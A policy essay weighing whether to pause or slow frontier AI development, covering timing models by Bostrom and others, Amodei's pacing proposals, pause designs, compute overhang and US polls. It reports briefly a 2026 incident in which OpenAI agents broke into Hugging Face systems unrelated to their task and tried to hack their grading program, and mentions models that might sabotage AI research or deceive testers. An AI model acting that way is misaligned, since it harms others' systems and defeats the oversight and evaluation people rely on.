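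Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work reduces the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to cover pauses and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that some pause is optimal in certain cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

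Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suppose that AI would speed up growth but was certain to kill everyone eventually, and calculate how far off extinction would have to be for people to accept it. With a γ of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the answer in one of their cases is about 196 years. It would be longer if people were more patient or expected less growth.

### Bostrom on timing

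Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease who is deciding whether to have risky surgery. Doing nothing is not safe, because everyone now alive will otherwise die, most of them within a few decades. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, so launching lengthens the average life as long as:

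(1 − risk of everyone dying) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33%.

These are startling numbers, but they are of limited use in judging a pause, because a pause is not a decision never to build superintelligence. Bostrom's second model is about when to launch. It implies that people should keep waiting as long as:

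yearly fall in the risk > (current death rate × chance that the launch goes well) − death rate after a successful launch

This is the break-even condition again, applied afresh at each moment. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best length of wait for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, including these:

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
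|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. If the research achieves nothing, waiting is pointless, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. The best choice also depends on how much people value the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, centuries of extra life count for much less, and with a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching.

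One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates what is lost by waiting. To match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, he assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies every year. The true figure is 0.76%, because the world's population is fairly young and most people's deaths are decades away. The difference matters a great deal for a pause of a year or two, though less over 40 years. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of eight months with his death rate and about a decade with the actual one. With safety work at the same pace, using the actual death rate also lowers the risk below which people should launch immediately, from about 19% to about 6%.

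Bostrom does see value in a pause late in development. Once developers have a nearly finished system, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety research, so he expects each month of delay to achieve much more then than it would earlier. His advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Binder used an earlier and simpler model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and also found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A worrying corollary, Binder added, is that people who care only about their own survival should accept even bigger risks.

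Bostrom's answer would change if systems short of superintelligence produced effective treatments for ageing. Fewer people would die while waiting, so a much longer delay would make sense. In one of his examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely to come quickly because new medicines need long trials, but producing such treatments is probably the best way existing models could support the case for a long pause.

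Gan models a different loss, the services that customers go without while a company concentrates on safety. He separates the danger of running an existing AI system from the danger of building a stronger one, and a pause removes only the second. Under one policy, a company devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, then resumes its old development schedule a year late, with all its spare computing power still going to safety. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 8% under this policy and 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

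However, they lose everything for the first two years, because the chips that would have served them are used for research. That is almost the reverse of an "AI summer" in which people enjoy the models they have. In a version that assumes more productive research, the company spends seven and a half months on safety alone and customers lose less, 4.1% over five years. Gan based all of this on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, so the percentages illustrate a trade-off and are not forecasts.

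### The case for haste

The strongest argument against waiting is medical. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Roughly five million people die each month. If he is right and a pause delays all of these cures, many of the people who die during each month of delay would die of something curable. They are alive today and will certainly die without treatment, while the catastrophe a pause is meant to prevent might never happen.

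A pause also leaves people exposed to pandemics, wars and other dangers that better AI might help prevent. Waiting is hardest on people who are old, sick or poor, because they have the least time left or the most to gain from a better world. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favour an earlier launch.

The usual reply, that a delay postpones these benefits while a catastrophe ends them, is true for society but not for someone who dies the year before a cure arrives. But a year of delay could be responsible for at most that year's deaths, which are 0.76% of people, whereas a catastrophe would kill everyone, including those still waiting for treatment. Even a small cut in the probability of catastrophe can therefore outweigh the harm of the delay.

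The size of the medical benefit is also uncertain. Researchers still have to test new drugs on patients, and companies have to manufacture them. A year without better models would delay few cures if existing models can already suggest more promising drugs than hospitals can test, but far more if better models would design drugs that failed less often in trials. Amodei offers his timetable as a personal belief, and few people could confidently say how much of it depends on the next generation of models.

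Despite his hopes for medicine, Amodei does not favour maximum speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". But he thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices could make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Still, Amodei is right that the risk is not fixed, since if it were, there would be nothing to gain from a pause or a slowdown.

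Häggström objects to this kind of calculation. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's calculations leave out consent, though he stresses that they are not a policy recommendation. The objection is strong, because a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, whereas a patient who chooses risky surgery risks only their own. But waiting would also affect people who never agreed to it, including patients who would rather take the risk.

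### If training had stopped at GPT-4

The 2023 open letter appeared just over a week after GPT-4, and developments since then give some idea of the benefits people would have lost if scaling had stopped.

The largest loss would have been in software. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could hardly produce a line of code that made sense, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI firms. Programmers would have found better ways to use GPT-4, but it could not have worked alone for hours as today's agents do. In mathematics, AI systems were solving research-level problems by February 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*), and they have since settled much more famous ones.

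Microsoft's medical diagnostic system came more than two years after GPT-4, but there is little sign so far that it or other newer models have lowered death rates. If scaling had stopped in 2023, probably few more people would have died so far. Most of the harm to patients would have come later, as doctors and drug researchers did without the better tools.

A stop would also have prevented some harms. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own for long, so they could not have carried out anything like the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The programming gains and the break-in both depended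 on the ability to carry out long tasks, so a stop probably could not have prevented the break-in without also giving up the gains.

The benefits lost depend heavily on the length of the stop. The letter asked for at least six months, and a pause of that length would have delayed most of these results by about as long. An indefinite stop would have prevented them and held back safety research too. Hindsight therefore gives a strong reason to reject an indefinite stop in 2023, but only a weak reason to reject the letter's six-month minimum.

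Hindsight is also biased towards carrying on, because people can see the benefits of the models that companies went on to build but not the risk of building them. Judging the decision only by its results would justify almost any gamble that happened to turn out well. If there had been a 2% chance of catastrophe between 2023 and 2026, the world would very probably look just as it does now.

In March 2023, nobody could have listed the proofs, programs and break-ins that would follow. People who judge today's models to be enough may be right that these models can do a great deal more good, but they likewise have little basis for predicting what the next ones would do. Their estimate of the forgone benefit could easily be too low, so a short pause with a date for reconsidering it is easier to defend than an indefinite one. Opponents of a pause cannot list the harms in advance either, so they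 have no better grounds for assuming that the next generation will be safe.

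## What a slowdown would restrict, what the time would buy, and how it could fail

People who want AI to slow down disagree about what to restrict. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* describes three main versions of a pause from a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous. A simple pause stops frontier training for a set time, such as six months. A surgical pause starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts as long as the leading developers can wait without losing their lead. A regulatory pause lasts until governments have an agency that can examine new models the way the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines.

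Nobody in the debate would defend the simple pause, although many participants had signed the open letter asking for one. Most people expected companies to spend more than six months preparing their next big training run anyway, so a six-month pause might have changed nothing.

### What each design would leave running

By the AI Futures Project's definition of pacing, what matters is how much later AIs above a given capability level arrive, not how much work stops in the meantime. The main designs leave very different things running:

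| Design | What companies must stop | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | Training anything more capable than existing models | Run and sell existing models |
| Pause triggered by dangerous capabilities | Training or releasing models that cross a danger threshold without adequate safeguards | Build larger models that stay below it |
| Ceiling on training compute | Any single training run above the limit | Train smaller models, improve algorithms, find new uses for old models |
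| Ceiling on research compute | Spending more than a set share of their chips on improving models | Serve customers, do safety research, do a little capability research |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Using their newest or most capable models for AI research | Sell those models, do research with older ones |

A temporary halt is the simplest to enforce, but the AI Futures Project sees two weaknesses in it. Companies could spend the time generating training data for later, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

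A pause triggered by dangerous capabilities restricts nothing until the danger appears, so people who doubt the danger can accept it too. Some companies have adopted a version of it in responsible scaling policies, where they promise to stop if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supported these policies in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He thought that people with very different views of the risk could agree on conditions for stopping, and that this agreement would make good regulation easier to get. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

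The AI Futures Project outlines a stricter version in which outside assessors estimate how much risk each company is running and the government sets a maximum, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Unlike a plain speed restriction, this would reward companies for choosing safer methods, even slow and expensive ones. The project admits that 1% is enormously high; US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The larger problem is that nobody can yet measure such a risk with any precision, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates. The project considered this the ideal system if done well, but now argues that it shouldn't be used yet.

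Ceilings on compute are easier to measure. Participants in the 2023 debate mostly had in mind a limit on single training runs, at about the compute used for GPT-4. The AI Futures Project would instead limit how a company divides up its chips: at least 70% for outside customers, 25% for safety research and the remaining 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, which would discourage them from slipping capability research into that budget, because competitors would get the results too. Even so, the project assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities about as much as using another 5% of the chips for capability research. Keeping the shares constant would also gain most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the project thinks time is worth less.

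A speed limit on recursive self-improvement restricts which AI systems can help with AI research. A government could allow none, set a maximum capability level, or let companies use only models that finished training some time ago (the AI Futures Project suggests nine months). The more of the research AI does, the more such a delay slows progress. If AI helps little in building its successors, the delay will barely slow progress, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid have little reason to object. The delay would also mean that a model capable of sabotaging AI research gets the opportunity later.

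The delay also fits the argument from existing benefits well, because customers keep what they have and can use each new model before the company's own researchers do. But auditors would need to see what the models were being asked to do and decide which tasks count as AI research.

### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026 and gave figures for it in November. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were barely capable of deception or cyberattacks, and Amodei writes that studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise.

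Two developments persuaded Amodei that progress is now too fast. First, since about the summer of 2026, AI has been doing much more of the work of building its successors, so it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the later break-in at Hugging Face. He thinks every frontier company should treat the break-in as its own failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

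His September plan has three steps, which can overlap:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in much the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help with some of this, because agreements between competitors can be illegal.
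3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei proposed that Congress pass a law with at least five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises them, and they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

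1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic offered voluntarily becomes compulsory.
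4. **A speed limit.** Companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

States could pass stricter laws than the federal one, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm it caused. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points.

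The fifth element is close to a pause triggered by dangerous capabilities, yet Amodei rejects pausing because he believes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

The first reason is a serious objection to a pause that only some countries join, but a weak one to a pause that they all join. The second also counts against his own plan, since a slowdown delays benefits too, though by less. As for the third, AI that could be built safely in ten years might still be dangerous to build in two, and Amodei himself thinks companies are now going too fast. His reasons justify preferring a coordinated slowdown to a halt by one country, but they don't show that a pause with wide international support would be a mistake.

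Other industry leaders have also moved toward supporting a slowdown. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its own model training, and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the companies share a safety standard. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

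Support from the industry also makes people suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why the company winning it should set the pace. Amodei's proposed law would partly address this concern by letting a government agency overrule Anthropic. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic decides for itself how much to slow down.

### How much time Anthropic's steps buy

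Anthropic announced several voluntary measures with the November essay. One is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wants to use the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, and it may extend the delay.

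The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving from capability teams to safety and security. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it during that time. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

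The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, even though six weeks sounds substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Some arithmetic shows how large the gap is. METR, which evaluates frontier models, measures progress by time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Six weeks is about 1.4 months. If all progress stopped for that long and then resumed at the old rate, time horizons at any later date would be this fraction of what they would otherwise have been:

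2^(−1.4/3.6) ≈ 0.77

They would be about 23% shorter. A delay of 2 to 3 days makes them only 1% to 2% shorter.

The gap is so wide because Anthropic has postponed only one training run. During the six weeks, its researchers can still test new algorithms, prepare data and improve existing models. A run that starts in January can use whatever they learn, so it will probably produce a better model than it would have in November. Competitors also carry on. Even if the estimate is five times too low, the delay gains only about two weeks.

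The estimate doesn't measure benefits to Anthropic such as securing the weights before the next model exists, which is useful however soon that model follows. It also covers only the training delay, but moving 100 people away from capability work might slow progress further.

Waiting periods gain more time because they apply to every new model. The table shows estimates from Lifland and from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's model to calculate the delay to superintelligence.

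| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delays are still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a rougher calculation. If six more generations of models separate recursive self-improvement from a loss of control, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the waits add up to 84 days. He considers even that hopelessly little, and it is more than double the delay Gould and Bostock found when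 they allowed research to continue.

All these forecasts depend on one group's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They still present a problem for Amodei's argument, because he hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment work, but the initial wait in his proposed law would gain about four or five months. To gain the time he says is needed, an agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or the capability thresholds would have to hold back models for long periods.

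### Whether to pause now or later

Alexander's surgical pause assumes that a month of safety research achieves more when researchers have advanced models to study. Those models can also do some of the research. The evidence of danger should also become clearer as AI improves, so governments and companies might agree to a longer pause later than they would now. Bostrom advises waiting to pause until a system is nearly finished, for similar reasons.

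Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, wants a pause as soon as possible. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she argues that going fast is not clearly good even for people who care only about their own interests, because winning the race may be worse than not winning if the winner can't control the resulting system.

Other supporters of an early pause think a later one would be much harder to achieve. Once AI can do most human work, stopping will mean giving up enormous profits. AI that can speed up safety research will also speed up capability research, perhaps by more, because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. A few people with such a system might secretly do research that once took a large laboratory, which would make any ban harder to enforce. But if AI puts many people out of work, voters may demand a pause that they would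 not insist on today.

Anyone who plans to wait has to recognise the right moment to act. At METR's rate, a government that acts four months late will face models that can handle tasks about twice as long. In 2023 researchers had good reason to wait for stronger models to study, but that reason has largely gone if Amodei is right about the current ones.

The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down matters most late in AI development, when AI is most dangerous and most useful for safety work. But it wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, to show other governments that the United States is serious and to leave time to negotiate. If the talks failed, US companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

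A related dispute is whether one company should stop by itself. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander criticised the strategy "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Pace (2026) quotes him in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* as saying that his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. If both fail, he wants to keep open a third option, in which those companies build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as possible, then use their lead to make it safe.

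The third option is a surgical pause by the leading companies, which must first race to get a big enough lead. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that in practice this amounts to racing for dominance, because each company decides that it is one of the good ones and therefore has to go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also wants people to stop building something that might kill everyone, but thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look.

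Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise in which one leading company would stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume the runs if no other company followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. That would limit its losses if the attempt failed, and its existing models would get more attention in the meantime.

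### Compute overhang and better algorithms

Alexander's main objection to a simple pause is compute overhang. Chips keep getting better during a pause, and companies may keep buying them. When the pause ends, companies can all train much larger models at once. Capability would then jump sharply, without the smaller steps that might have revealed problems while they were still easy to fix.

The overhang could grow quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued through a pause, the computing power sold per quarter would be 1.6 times as large after six months, 2.5 times after a year and more than six times after two. After six weeks, it would be only about 11% larger, so overhang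 is a minor worry for a delay like Anthropic's.

An overhang does not normally make a given model arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. In the worst case, companies would catch up as soon as the pause ended and have the same models they would have had anyway. They would have lost the chance to learn from the models in between, but the world would still have had extra time before the jump. The catch-up would probably be slower, because companies take months to plan and train a frontier model and don't know in advance which methods will work at a larger scale.

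Governments could also limit how fast companies resume scaling after a pause. A reply to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests pausing first and then increasing capabilities slowly if safety researchers need stronger models. Governments might, for example, let companies at most double their training compute every six months, however many chips they had. This answers the objection as long as the limits hold. If the pause collapses because a new government abandons it or a rival breaks it, nobody would enforce a gradual return.

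Including chip production in the pause would prevent much of the overhang, but it would hurt people who use existing models, since more chips make those models cheaper to run. Companies could later use the same chips to train a much larger model. A pause that lets the benefits of existing AI keep growing therefore tends to build up an overhang, unless regulators can reliably stop companies from switching chips back to training.

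Algorithms would keep improving too, though a pause would slow this somewhat because researchers would have fewer large models on which to test ideas. At the recent rate of improvement, two- to sixfold a year, training a given model would take between 1/4 and 1/36 as much compute after two years. A fixed ceiling on compute would therefore allow steadily more capable models. To hold capability constant, the government would have to lower the ceiling every year to between a half and a sixth of its previous level, and the permitted training runs would become small enough to hide.

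Alexander concludes that any pause must be temporary, because people will eventually be able to train dangerous models on ordinary computers. In 2023 he tried drastic limits on computing power in a forecasting tool, and the predicted date for transformative change moved from 2040 to 2070 at most. Thirty more years would help safety research enormously, so the fact that a pause would be temporary is a weak argument against pausing, though a good one against relying on compute limits alone. Restricting the use of AI in AI research would also help, because existing models can now do much of the work of finding better algorithms.

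### Whether safety research needs stronger models

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would damage the alignment research it is meant to help. By her account, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. She considers most of this work useless and some of it harmful, because it spread misleading ideas about how AI would behave. Progress came when researchers could train real language models to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. She expects a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false theories become accepted because nobody can test them.

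Her critics in the comments replied that a well-mannered model may be playing a nicer character without having adopted the goals its developers want. They also pointed out that one approach's failure doesn't show that another will succeed. The reply to the LessWrong post adds that very little effort has gone into theoretical alignment, so people can't yet know how far it would get without stronger models.

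Belrose's history is a good reason not to have stopped before GPT-3, but a much weaker reason not to stop now. In a 2026 pause, researchers would keep every existing model, so they would not have to go back to theory, and they could study each model for longer than they do now. Her argument would still apply to problems that appear only in more capable systems. A technique that works on today's models might fail on a system much better at deceiving its testers, and researchers can't check that until such a system exists.

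Belrose also opposes an international pause even if it works. She puts the chance of existential catastrophe from an alignment failure at 1% to 2%, and the chance of tyranny after a successful global pause at 30% to 40%, because enforcing the pause would probably require something like a world government. If those estimates are right, a pause is clearly a bad idea, since it could remove at most two percentage points of risk. The policy researcher David Manheim replied that countries had limited nuclear weapons and banned ozone-destroying chemicals by treaty without creating a world government. Alexander also thinks such treaties are far more likely to fail than to produce a dictatorship. The historical record supports Manheim and Alexander, and Belrose's estimate of the alignment risk is well below the researchers' medians of 5% to 10%.

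### Pauses that are too weak or never end

Karnofsky put the risk of misaligned AI running the world between 10% and 90% if developers built AI that powerful soon. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would stop improving general AI, building the chips most useful for large training runs, and looking for algorithms that make those runs more effective. It would resume only when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then stop again. He thought this might reasonably take decades.

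He was much less sure about campaigning for a pause, because the campaign might produce only a partial one. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A government might ban large training runs but leave chips and algorithms alone, so that progress became extraordinarily fast when the ban ended. If the rules relied on companies' honesty, the most careful people would drop out, leaving AI development to the least careful.

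A pause could also last much longer than its supporters intended. Barnett pointed to temporary moratoria on nuclear testing and genetic engineering that became permanent, and to safety rules so strict that companies almost stopped building nuclear plants. A fixed end date reduces this danger, but companies would then know exactly when to have their chips ready. Regular reviews with published conditions for resuming seem a better compromise. Opponents often ask how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. Supporters answer that companies that keep scaling cannot know whether it is safe to continue, either.

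Karnofsky thought a US law against training runs larger than existing ones would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on chips or algorithms. It would show other countries how seriously Americans took the danger. But he expected a pause by executive order to do harm if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He held both opinions with little confidence.

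## What polls say about slowing, pausing or stopping AI

Karnofsky would probably welcome a law against larger training runs if it had broad public support. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but most pollsters don't ask what they want done about it. CBS News went further in a September poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That is closer to the pacing Amodei proposes than to the halt called for in the 2023 open letter.

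### The pace of AI

Several national polls asked Americans about the pace of AI in 2026, starting with Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The online polling company YouGov asked twice for The Economist magazine, once in early May (The Economist/YouGov, 2026) and again three weeks later with different wording (The Economist/YouGov, 2026).

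The newest figures are from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the survey, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the full breakdown of answers. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) is older, but its survey gave respondents an argument for each side.

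| Poll and dates | US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 18–24 January 2024 | 1,000 or 3,000 (Verasight gives both) | Whether to speed up AI development, to make lives better and economies richer, or slow it down because of safety risks | Slow down 47%, speed up 24%, neither 29% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
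| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 1,549 | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | Too fast 71%, right pace 27%, too slowly 2% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 1,604 | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" (with a "don't know" option) | Too quickly 65%, about right 22%, too slowly 1%, don't know 12% |
| AP-NORC, from Ortutay and Sanders, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

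In all four polls from 2026, between 63% and 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and very few thought it too slow. The results vary partly because only some polls offered "don't know" as an answer. YouGov offered three answers in early May and added "don't know" three weeks later. The share choosing "too fast" fell by six points, slightly more than chance would usually produce in samples of that size. But excluding the 12% who didn't know, the later result was 74% too fast, 25% about right and 1% too slow, so opinion had probably not changed much. The same adjustment to Pew's figures gives 75%, 23% and 2%.

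Many people polled about AI have no firm view. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes interviews, that Pew often includes "not sure" as an option in its questions about AI. On some questions, the share who choose it is in the high teens to low twenties of percent. When a pollster leaves the option out, these people have to pick a side or skip the question, and the majority looks bigger than it is.

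The AP-NORC result is harder to explain. Almost everyone chose one of the three main answers, as in YouGov's first poll, yet only 64% said "too fast". Another 8% said "too slow", four times the share in any other poll on pace. AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States, which may have made some people think of competition with China. These polls don't show that more people came to think AI was moving too fast after the Hugging Face break-in and the industry's own warnings that summer.

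General concern about AI is also about the same as it was in 2023, though AI has become far more capable since then. Every year Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and was 52% again in June 2026. The share who were more excited was 9% in June 2026, half what it had been in 2021.

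Other measures show a larger shift. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten adults in a Bentley University and Gallup survey said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Gallup (2026) describes this as a reversal after two years of improving attitudes. Public opinion has not become friendlier to AI, but how much it has worsened depends on the question asked.

### What people may mean by "too fast"

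People can think AI is moving too fast for reasons that have little to do with training larger models. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who was worried about losing his job, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. A scaling pause would let companies keep expanding their use of existing AI, which supporters of the benefits argument consider an advantage. Someone in Theusch's position might instead want limits on AI use and not care whether companies train new models.

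Many people share Theusch's concern. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and roughly as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. A pause on scaling would help much more with keeping AI under human control than with protecting workers.

Other people may think AI is moving too fast for the law to keep up. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government was going to let AI companies do whatever they want. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of survey respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Even more Americans, 86%, favour independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac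 University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government could satisfy many of these people by making companies test their models before release, which would delay training runs only if a test went badly.

In the late May YouGov poll, 60% opposed a new data centre in their own community and 24% supported one, while 48% thought new data centres were bad for the country. Blocking data centres would eventually slow scaling, but many opponents may care more about electricity bills, water or noise than about slowing AI. Some would be satisfied if the company built the same data centre in another state and trained the same model there.

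In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. This question sounds similar, but it measures surprise, which can be pleasant or unpleasant, rather than whether people want AI development to slow down.

Pollsters can't easily separate all these views. Yam explained that surveys of the general public ask about broad attitudes and avoid technical terms, because even an idea that seems obvious to specialists may be unfamiliar to most people. But a pollster testing the case for a pause based on existing systems' benefits would first have to explain that ChatGPT would stay online. None of the questions in the table includes that explanation, so some respondents may well have imagined losing the tools they use.

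### Slowing without stopping

CBS News' result makes sense given respondents' other answers. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried that it would take jobs, and most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Someone with all these views has good reasons to want AI to develop more slowly, but also a reason not to give it up.

Other polls also show mixed views, with more negative than positive. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite (Washington Times, 2026). Annenberg found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% a positive one. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that most Americans considered AI's present impact on society mixed, while 35% considered it negative and 10% positive.

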